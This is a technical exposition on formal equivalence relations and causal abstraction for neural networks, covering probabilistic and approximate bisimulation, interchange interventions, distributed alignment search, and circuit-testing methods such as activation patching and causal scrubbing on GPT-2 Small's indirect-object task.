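Ordinary simulation depends only on which steps are possible. A language model gives every token some probability at every step, because the exponential of a logit is always positive. If a program samples from these probabilities without restriction, every sequence of tokens is a possible output. Any two models with the same vocabulary are then bisimilar, and "never writes the word *send*" is false of both. Programs often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which makes the relation less trivial, but two models that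 choose "yes" with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 can still be bisimilar.

Larsen and Skou therefore introduced probabilistic bisimulation. It divides the states into groups so that any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

P(s, x, C) = P(t, x, C)

for every action x and every group C. P(s, x, C) is the total probability that action x takes the system from s to some state in C. Suppose that one agent, after reading a file, becomes ready to send with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters one of two states in which it is ready to write, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Another agent has a single "ready to write" state, which it enters with probability 0.5. If the agents behave alike from then on, they are probabilistically bisimilar, because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Replacing the second probability in this sum with 0.21, and the probability of being ready to send with 0.49, would break the relation.

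### Agreement within a tolerance

Such exact equality is rarely realistic, so engineers allow a tolerance ε for measured quantities. Zamani, Mazo and colleagues do this in *Symbolic Abstractions of Networked Control Systems* for machines controlled over an unreliable communication network. In an ε-approximate simulation, every starting state of the real system is paired with a starting state of the model, the outputs of paired states differ by at most ε, and the model can match every step of the real system with a step that leads to paired states again. An approximate bisimulation also requires these conditions to hold with the systems swapped.

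The tolerance has to hold after every step, so it matters whether errors grow. Suppose a system halves its current value x at each step and adds an input u, while a model does the same and then rounds to the nearest 0.1. Pair any two values that differ by at most 0.1. After a step with the same input, halving reduces the difference to at most 0.05 and rounding adds at most 0.05, so the new values still differ by at most 0.1. The pairing is therefore an approximate simulation with ε = 0.1. If the system doubled x instead, a difference of 0.1 could grow to more than 100 after ten steps, even without rounding. Zamani and colleagues cite results that provide finite, approximately bisimilar models for systems in which the effect of the starting point dies away. For a wider class of systems, including some unstable ones, they cite weaker results that provide only simulations.

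A safety limit needs a margin of ε. To show that the network's output never exceeds 5 when ε is 0.1, a researcher has to show that the model's output never exceeds 4.9. If a researcher compares the network with a detailed model, and that model with a simpler one, the tolerances add up.

A small tolerance on the probabilities at each step can allow a large difference over a whole run. For example, an agent that sends with probability 0.001 at each step differs only slightly per step from one that never sends, but over 1,000 steps it has a 63% chance of sending at least once. For a claim about whole runs, the researcher therefore needs a tolerance on the probability of the whole run.

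### Deterministic systems, and networks A and B again

In a deterministic system, no state has two transitions with the same label that lead to different states. U is deterministic, but V and W are not, because each can start in two ways. Trace equivalence, simulation in both directions and bisimulation coincide between deterministic systems.

If two deterministic systems S and T are trace equivalent, pairing the states they reach by the same trace gives a bisimulation. Suppose a trace w takes S to state s and T to state t, and s allows an action x. Then w followed by x is a trace of S, and so also of T. Since t is the only state T can reach by w, t must allow x too. The same argument works in the other direction. Park proved a version of this for finite automata. He also showed that T simulates S if T is deterministic and has all the traces of S, even if S is not deterministic.

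A language model is deterministic in this sense even when it samples, if the tokens are the labels, because the text so far and the next token determine the new text. Simplifying the model can remove this property. If a researcher groups all texts in which the agent has read a file into one abstract state, the same next action may lead to different abstract states, so the choice of relation matters again.

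Networks A and B are deterministic too. If the labels are only their inputs and outputs, the networks have the same eight complete traces, so they are bisimilar. The bisimulation pairs any two intermediate states that lead to the same total. For example, it pairs A's state (1, 0) with both (0, 1) and (1, 0) in B. A and B did not meet Buller's definition of strong equivalence because a function cannot map one state to two states, whereas a simulation relation can pair one state with several.

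No stronger relation over inputs and outputs will separate the two networks, so the researcher has to change the labels. If she adds the hidden unit's value to them, the traces of A and B differ on every input where a and c differ, and even the weakest relation distinguishes the networks.

Network G, whose hidden unit has no effect on its output, still has the same traces as A. To tell them apart, the researcher can treat the earlier intervention, setting h to 0, as an extra action between input and output. All the networks remain deterministic with this action, so comparing their traces is enough, as long as the traces include what happens when she intervenes.

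## Adding interventions: causal abstraction

A researcher who intervenes on a network and then compares it with a simpler account has to know which change to the account matches her change to the network. Causal abstraction provides a rule for this. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results.

### A network as a causal model

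A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and equations that define how some variables depend on others. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context determines every value in the model.

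Network A becomes a causal model with three exogenous variables, u₁, u₂ and u₃, which supply the input bits, and five equations:

a = u₁, b = u₂, c = u₃, h = a + b, y = h + c

The intervention h ← 2 replaces the equation for h with h = 2 and leaves the other four equations unchanged. In the context 1, 0, 0, it changes the output from 1 to 2. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats deep networks in the same way, with the activations as the variables.

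A neural network's weights already specify its equations, whereas scientists who build causal models of the economy or the climate usually have to estimate the equations from incomplete data. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty with networks as finding a simpler causal structure that leaves out irrelevant detail.

A causal model can also include a set of allowed interventions, because some changes are impossible or make no sense. For example, in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) doubt that it makes sense to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

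### The state map and the intervention map

Let M be a simpler model with the same three inputs and the equations S = a + b and T = S + c. The state map τ translates every state of the network into a state of M. For network A, it copies the input bits and sets S = h and T = y.

The intervention map ω takes interventions on the network to interventions on M. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) derives it from τ. To translate an intervention, one applies τ to every network state that has the values the intervention sets. If the results are exactly the states of M in which certain variables have certain values, the translation sets those variables to those values. In A, the states with h = 2 correspond exactly to the states of M with S = 2, so h ← 2 becomes S ← 2.

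Some interventions have no translation. Suppose network E has two hidden units, k₁ and k₂, which copy a and b, and its output is k₁ + k₂ + c. If τ sets S = k₁ + k₂, then setting both units to 1 translates to S ← 2. Setting only k₁ to 1 restricts S to 1 or 2, and no intervention on M does that.

M is an abstraction of a network N if the following holds for every context u and every allowed intervention i:

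τ(N(u, i)) = M(τᵤ(u), ω(i))

N(u, i) is the state the network reaches in context u after intervention i, and τᵤ translates contexts. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting state. On the right, she translates the intervention and then carries it out in M. Both must give the same state, which is what it means for the diagram of the four maps to commute.

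For the context 1, 0, 0 and the intervention h ← 2, both routes give S = 2 and T = 2 in network A. In network G, whose hidden unit has no effect on the output, the total stays at 1, so the first route gives T = 1 and the second gives T = 2. Network B fails even without an intervention, because its hidden unit is 0 in this context while S is 1.

### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

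The modern definitions start with *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which uses probabilities over contexts. It defines a simpler model as an exact transformation of a detailed one if, for each allowed intervention, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probability distribution as applying the translated intervention to the simpler model. The definition also requires ω to reach every allowed intervention on the simpler model and to preserve order, meaning that if one intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

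Their example of a failure is cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the disease and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which Rubenstein and colleagues describe as having opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can change the total by the same amount. Both diets then translate into the same intervention on the total but have different results, so no model with only the total can match both. A researcher who adds up two activations with opposite effects on the output will have the same problem.

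Beckers and Halpern found this definition too permissive. Two unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other if each has only one context with positive probability and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every distribution over contexts.

This still leaves too much freedom in the choice of ω. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in one model but has its own source in the other. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting X₁ and X₂ to a common value in the second. If ω can be chosen freely, it can pair these interventions, and each model then counts as a transformation of the other, even though only one has a causal link between the variables. Deriving ω from τ rules this out.

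Beckers and Halpern also require τ to be surjective, so every state of the simpler model corresponds to at least one state of the detailed one. Otherwise the simpler model could contain an extra switch that has no counterpart in the system. A model that meets all these conditions is a τ-abstraction. Rubenstein's group did not require surjectivity, but *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats it as essential to any abstraction relation.

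A strong τ-abstraction must also support every possible intervention on the simpler model, and must match every intervention on the detailed model that ω can translate. This requirement can be too strict. Suppose the detailed model has an object's mass m, speed v and height z, and the simpler one has its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mz. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so ω translates it as no intervention. But if v and z are both 1, fixing the mass at m gives energies of 0.5m and 9.81m, which depend on m. The energy model is therefore not a strong τ-abstraction, though it is still a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set all three variables together.

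In another example, a grid has 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the simpler model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so setting one count restricts the other. Two variables in a simple account of a network can have the same problem if they depend on the same activation.

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction that avoids such overlaps by dividing the detailed variables into separate groups, each of which determines one variable of the simpler model. One further group may contain variables that the simpler model ignores. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes abstractions that it classifies as strong but not constructive, so whether the conjecture holds depends on those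 conditions.

### Approximate abstraction

Few scientific models meet an exact standard. Beckers and colleagues use the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. Other researchers had built a simple causal model of it from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature, and the model's predictions were informative but not perfect. To measure the error, Beckers and colleagues compare the two routes for each context and intervention and take the largest distance between the resulting states. If this distance is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction. When α = 0, it is an ordinary τ-abstraction.

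The researcher can weight each variable in the distance by how much she cares about it. A weight of zero removes the variable from the comparison.

The worst case may also be irrelevant. Somebody could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do so. Beckers and colleagues introduce an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a simple intervention. They average the error over these ways and over contexts, then take the largest average error across the simple interventions.

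Errors can grow when τ maps a detailed model to a simple one, because distances on the two levels are in different units. Suppose a variant of network A stores the partial sum as 0, 0.01 or 0.02, so that τ multiplies the activation by 100. An error of 0.005 in the activation then becomes an error of 0.5 in S. If a researcher later simplifies M, the error this introduces does not go through τ, so τ does not enlarge it.

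### Interchange interventions on networks A and B

Geiger and colleagues turned the definition of constructive abstraction into an experimental method for neural networks. A researcher proposes a causal model, looks for activations that might correspond to its variables, and tests each correspondence with interchange interventions. She runs the network on a base input but replaces the chosen activations with the values they had on a second, source input. She then makes the corresponding replacement in the causal model and compares its output with the network's.

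They explain it with a network that adds three digits, in which some location L is supposed to hold the sum of the first two. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6, the model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to test. If the network's output matches the model's prediction for every pair, each intervention on the model's partial sum has an equivalent at L. The researcher doesn't have to know how the network encodes 9, because the network produces the activation itself when it processes the source.

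L may also receive connections from the third digit, as long as that digit makes no difference to what L contributes to the output. A simple model can therefore have far fewer connections than the network it describes.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network gives the output that the model predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes an IIA of 1 for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model and in the network. That conclusion follows only if the tests cover every possible intervention. This is feasible for networks A and B, because eight bases and eight sources make 64 pairs.

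The base input is a, b, c and the source input is a′, b′, c′. The model takes its partial sum from the source, so it predicts a′ + b′ + c. Network A outputs this total for all 64 pairs of base and source inputs. In network B, the hidden unit carries over b′ + c′ from the source, so the output is a + b′ + c′.

Take the base 1, 0, 0 and the source 0, 0, 1:

| | Value from the source | Value from the base | Output |
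|---|---|---|---|
| Model | S = 0 + 0 = 0 | c = 0 | 0 |
| Network A | h = 0 + 0 = 0 | c = 0 | 0 |
| Network B | h = 0 + 1 = 1 | a = 1 | 2 |

B fails on this pair if the researcher compares exact totals. If she records only whether the total is odd or even, B passes, because 0 and 2 are both even. If the source is 0, 1, 0 instead, the model predicts 1 and B gives 2. B then fails the parity test, but it would pass a test that recorded only whether the total is at least 1.

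The scores over all 64 pairs, with network G added, are:

| What the researcher compares | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Whether the total is odd or even | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Whether the total is at least 1 | 64 | 52 | 52 |

B's exact total is right when a − c equals a′ − c′. Of the four settings of a and c, two give a difference of 0, one gives 1 and one gives −1, so 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 of the 16 combinations match. Each match holds for all four settings of b and b′, so the score is 6 × 4 = 24. The parities agree in half of the 64 combinations, so their score is 32. For the last row, both totals are at least 1 in all 32 pairs where b′ = 1. In the other 32, the model predicts 0 only if a′ and c are both 0, and B gives 0 only if a and c′ are both 0. The two agree in 20 of these, so the score is 32 + 20 = 52.

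A coarser observable cannot lower the score, because equal totals always have equal parities. The score of 52 out of 64, or 81%, is not substantial support for the model, because G gets the same score even though changing its hidden unit has no effect. Researchers should therefore compare outputs as finely as the claim requires, and report the score of a network that ignores the intervention. Coarse observables are common in practice. For example, Sutter and colleagues translate a network's output into the single most likely answer in their version of the definition.

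The choice of pairs also affects the score. G passes on exactly the 24 pairs where the base and source have the same partial sum and the model therefore predicts no change. Without those pairs, G scores 0 out of 40 and B scores 14 out of 40.

Approximate abstraction measures the size of the errors, which IIA does not. B's total is wrong by at most 2, and by 0.75 on average over the 64 pairs.

In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judged logical relations between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The network based on BERT, an early transformer, answered 88% of the test examples correctly, while the one with an older recurrent design answered 46% correctly. They compared both networks with simplified versions of the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers. The BERT network partly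 matched this structure, but they found no sign of it in the recurrent network.

### Information spread across several units

In network A, the partial sum has a hidden unit to itself. In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many units that also carry other information. Network D is a small example. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c
h₂ = −0.8(a + b) + 0.6c

The network's output is 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂, which equals a + b + c. For the base input (1, 0, 0) and the source input (1, 1, 1), model M predicts 2 + 0 = 2. Replacing the base value of h₁ with its source value gives 2.96, doing the same for h₂ alone gives 1.04, and replacing both gives 3. No choice of units to replace gives the predicted 2.

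But h₁ and h₂ are the partial sum and c after a rotation. The researcher can undo the rotation, which gives (1, 0) for the base and (2, 1) for the source. She then replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's to get (2, 0), and rotates this into the network's coordinates to get h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = −1.6. The output is now 1.68 + 0.32 = 2, as the model predicts.

In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns it. The researcher assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable of the causal model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further group of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. If R is the rotation and P keeps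 only the coordinates assigned to S, the new hidden state is

h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

where I leaves every coordinate unchanged. The network then completes its run from h_new. Gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, adjusts R in small steps to bring the output closer to the model's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed, since the aim is to find a structure and not to create one.

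In the original experiments, DAS found perfect matches for two relations, equality between objects and entailment between words. Further analysis showed that the entailment representation, unlike the equality representation, could be broken down into representations of the individual inputs. The network had therefore not replaced the two words with a single "entails" variable.

With DAS, the researcher must choose how many coordinates to use for each variable and repeat the search for different choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number. It multiplies each rotated coordinate by a value between 0 and 1, so during training a coordinate can come partly from the source and partly from the base. The paper applied Boundless DAS to the language model Alpaca.

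An intervention on a rotated coordinate does not set any one unit to a constant, so it falls outside the basic definition of an intervention. The longer theoretical paper by Geiger's group, *Causal Abstraction* (2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025), extends the definition to cover this case. It uses "interventionals", which replace a variable's equation with a new one that can depend on the old one. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), interventionals are necessary for a rigorous treatment of variables that correspond to linear subspaces (directions or planes in the space of activations).

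*Causal Abstraction* also distinguishes bijective translations, which keep all the detail, from constructive abstractions, which lose some. A rotation is a bijective translation. The paper divides constructive abstraction into three operations. Marginalisation removes variables that the simple model ignores, such as a spare unit if network E had one. A variable merge combines E's k₁ and k₂ into one variable with four values, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A value merge then treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same value, S = 1. The result is a valid abstraction, although no single unit in E holds the sum.

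Nothing in the definition limits the translation to rotations, but Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such limit the test becomes trivial.

### Interventions as labelled actions

Causal abstraction is closely related to simulation between transition systems. Let each state be a causal model together with the interventions made so far, and let each transition be a further intervention, which is its label. When a researcher sets h to 2 in network A, model M has to match this step with S ← 2. Unlike in ordinary simulation, the two labels differ, and ω specifies which labels correspond.

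Rubenstein and colleagues prove a result of this form and draw interventions as labelled arrows between probability distributions. If intervention j extends intervention i, then moving from i to j in the detailed model and then translating gives the same distribution as translating first and then making the corresponding move in the simple model. The simple model can therefore match each step of the detailed one, and the resulting states still correspond.

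The network may not be able to match every step that the model takes. Suppose only three interventions on network E are allowed: doing nothing, setting k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, and setting k₁ = 0, k₂ = 1 and c = 1. They translate as doing nothing, S ← 1, and S ← 1 together with c ← 1. After S ← 1, model M can then set c to 1. The network cannot match this step, because it would have to change k₁ and k₂. So M simulates the network, but the two are not bisimilar. A constructive abstraction does not have this problem, since it allows every intervention that ω can translate and its variables correspond to separate groups of units.

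An intervention without a translation has no label in the simple model, so the model cannot predict its effects. In E, M predicts what happens when both hidden units are set to 0, but not what happens when k₁ fails and k₂ keeps working. Anyone using M to predict the effects of damage needs to check which kinds of damage it covers.

### Abstraction, implementation and simulation

Model M is an abstraction of network A, and A is an implementation of M. One model can have many implementations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and generated 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva regard a successful alignment between an algorithm and a network as necessary but not sufficient for saying that the network really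 implements the algorithm.

Simulation has a less settled meaning. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) say that two networks simulate each other if they give approximately the same output for the same input, and treat this as independent of causal abstraction. A and B simulate each other in this sense, but whether they do in Milner's sense depends on the labels.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, uses "simulation" for a relation that also involves an observer. He assumes that abstraction, implementation and simulation all require causal consistency between two systems, but that one system can simulate another for one person and not for someone else. The observer has a causal model of the thing simulated, ways of presenting its situations to the simulator as prompts, and her own state map for interpreting the answers. Simmons proposes that a language model simulates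 something for her if her causal model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the language model. He calls this a hypothesis and illustrates it, but doesn't argue for it.

His example is a fair coin. An observer prompts a language model to flip a coin and interprets the answers "Heads" and "Tails". If the model answers "H" and "T" with equal probability, the simulation fails for her because her state map does not cover those answers. It succeeds for an observer whose map includes them, with no change to the language model. The sampling method also matters, because if the program always takes the most likely answer, even a slight bias towards heads makes every toss heads.

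A researcher therefore has to choose both the state map and the level of abstraction before the test. The coin example uses only the model's outputs and assumes that the observer never intervenes, so success means that two behavioural descriptions agree.

The condition that Simmons uses also compares overall probability distributions, which can hide a difference inside the network. Suppose a teacher thinks that a pupil adds the first two of three bits before the third, and she wants to know whether network B simulates the pupil. She reads the partial sum from h and gives B all eight inputs equally often. Each combination of h and total then occurs as often in B as the same combination of partial sum and total does in her model of the pupil. B therefore meets the condition, although h has the wrong value on half the inputs. To detect this, she has to compare h with the partial sum on each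 input.

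## Testing a mechanistic account inside a trained network

A researcher can try every interchange intervention on networks A and B, but not on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. (An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one.) She has to choose what to test, usually in this order:

1. Write down the hypothesis, including which parts of the network do not matter.
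2. Choose inputs on which the network shows the behaviour, and contrast inputs that lack the information under study.
3. Choose which components to change.
4. Choose the values that replace their activations.
5. Choose a score for the output.
6. Change the parts that the hypothesis leaves out, and check that the behaviour survives.

Researchers have not agreed on how to make these choices. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and often do not define the units they study. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still calls for standardised evaluation and proposes a framework for it.

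### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

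Their hypothesis was that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They specified which attention heads perform each step. Without that detail the hypothesis would be hard to test, because the claim that some heads find the right name fits almost any result.

The contrast prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and there is no right answer. A good contrast prompt removes the information under study and keeps everything else, in this case the grammar. If the contrast prompts also repeated a name, their activations would still signal a repetition, and heads that detect repetition would seem to have no effect.

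The score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49%, since other words are also possible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare unless the prompts and the scoring rule are the same.

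The logit difference can also stay the same when an intervention damages the model's output. If an intervention lowers the logits of both names by 5, their difference does not change, although the model may now give "them" a higher probability than either name. A researcher can detect this by also recording the probability of the right name.

### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching is an interchange intervention with the original ("clean") prompt as the base and a contrast prompt as the source. To test one attention head, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the head's activation with the one it had on the contrast prompt, and lets the rest of the run continue. The researcher then compares the logit difference with that of an unpatched run on the clean prompt.

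She can also start from the contrast prompt and insert clean activations. In either case, she can change the circuit (the components and connections that supposedly produce the behaviour) or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues list the four resulting tests:

| Starting prompt | Change | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contrast activations in the circuit | The model loses the behaviour |
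| Contrast | Clean activations in the circuit | The model regains the behaviour |
| Clean | Contrast activations outside the circuit | The model keeps the behaviour |
| Contrast | Clean activations outside the circuit | The model still fails |

These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. Changing one of them on the clean prompt has no effect, so it looks unimportant, but restoring it on the contrast prompt brings back the right answer. If the model needs both heads, changing one on the clean prompt removes the right answer, but restoring only that one on the contrast prompt does not bring it back.

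Activation patching can also miss effects that cancel out. Suppose a unit h feeds a later unit k, which computes −h, and the output is h + k + c. Raising h from 0 to 1 lowers k from 0 to −1, so the output stays the same and h appears to have no effect.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate such effects. It replaces the activation only along chosen paths, while the rest of the network receives the original value. In the example, patching the direct path raises the output by 1, and patching the path through k lowers it by 1. To measure a head's direct effect on GPT-2's logits, Wang and colleagues let the change pass through the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, but not through other attention heads.

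Patching paths is more precise than patching whole components, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Many studies therefore patch edges, each of which connects one component to a later one.

### What to put in place of an activation

The simplest replacement value is zero. The main alternatives are the component's mean activation over a set of prompts and its activation on another prompt, which researchers call resampling.

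| Replacement | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no other prompts, and also removes what the component contributes on every input | A component that carries no information about the input can look essential |
| Mean | Keeps the constant contribution and gives the same value in every run | The mean may be a value that the component never takes |
| Resampled | Uses only values that the component really takes | The result varies from draw to draw, and information common to both prompts survives |

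Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input and a later unit subtracts 5. Setting the first unit to zero makes the output wrong by 5, although the unit carries no information about the input. Replacing its output with its mean, or with its value on another input (resampling), changes nothing, because both are 5. Now suppose a unit outputs −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer uses only the absolute value. Replacing the unit's output with its mean, 0, changes the absolute value from 1 to 0, which makes the sign seem to matter. Resampling keeps the absolute value at 1 and so correctly shows that the sign has no effect.

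*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. Researchers usually want to test the claim that a component carries no task-relevant information. Setting the component to zero or to its mean instead tests whether a slightly different network would still work. Some add random noise to the input, but the post points out that this may have no effect if the activations are much larger than the noise.

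Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they used mean activations over the contrast prompts instead. They calculated a separate mean for each template, because the same token position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

According to Miller and colleagues, the right replacement value depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. They recommend zeros if it should explain why the model outputs a name at all, and means if it should explain only which name the model outputs, because means preserve the information that a name comes next.

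Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This edge counts as part of the circuit when it is tested by setting its activation to zero, which destroys the position information, but not when it is tested by resampling, which changes nothing. An earlier study had scored three automatic search methods that use or approximate resampling against the circuit required when edges are set to zero, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling and had all three methods test edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

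### From the output back to the input

Wang and colleagues started at the output and traced the circuit backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The heads also copied names in general, since when Wang and colleagues calculated what they would output if they attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

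The researchers then looked for what directs the Name Movers to "Mary". Using path patching, they found four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject). When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The S-Inhibition Heads depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

The account covers only attention heads. The MLP layers ran normally in all these tests, and replacing every MLP layer except the first made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore could not find the indirect object on their own.

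To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three Name Movers at once with their mean values. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A researcher who had run only this test would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues added the eight most influential of these other heads to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. They suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

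### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the researcher replaces every head outside circuit C with its mean, and let F(M) be the average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues used three tests:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "without K".
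- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K such that |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

For the IOI circuit, the first difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Testing for completeness detects redundant components that testing for faithfulness misses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the right answer, and either is enough. A circuit with only one route is faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds through the other route.

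The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference of 3.56. The circuit failed this hardest version of the test. Most of the subsets built this way had no obvious interpretation.

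On minimality, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K, which is a weak standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, tested six published circuits and found that two of them approximated the model about as well with 20% of their edges removed.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness difference was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the less complete circuit would look better on this test alone. Tests using random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was missing heads. The targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

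If the model rules out repeated names, as the account claims, then repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account did not cover.

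### When the score depends on the test

The 87% figure applies to one way of running the test. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used resampled values instead of means, and when they replaced activations at every token position. The score also rose with the number of contrast prompts used to compute the means.

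A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt (75% and 500%) and then averaging gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores on the IOI prompts.

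A circuit can also match the model on average while failing on individual prompts, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores below 0% or above 100% are a sign of this offsetting, so researchers should report the spread as well as the mean.

Starting from the contrast prompt can make the test too easy. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restored clean activations in IOI circuits of different sizes and measured how much of the behaviour returned:

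recovery = (g_patched − g_contrast) / (g_clean − g_contrast)

Here g is the logit difference, and Asiaee limits the result to between 0 and 1. If g is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −0.5 on the contrast prompt and 3.1 after patching, recovery is 0.9. Circuits with 3 to 13 heads all scored between 0.959 and 0.972, and the three Name Movers alone scored 0.964. This is probably because the Name Movers' clean activations already contain the right name, so restoring them supplies the answer without testing how the model found it. Limiting the result to 1 also hides cases where patching raises g above its clean value. To test the earlier steps, a researcher has to start from the clean prompt and change what is outside the circuit.

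### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually tests one claim at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis by making, in the same run, all the replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. A program then works backwards from the output:

1. It picks a reference input at random.
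2. For each part that feeds the output and has a variable in the hypothesis, it picks another input on which that variable has the same value.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, it picks one input at random and uses their activations on it.
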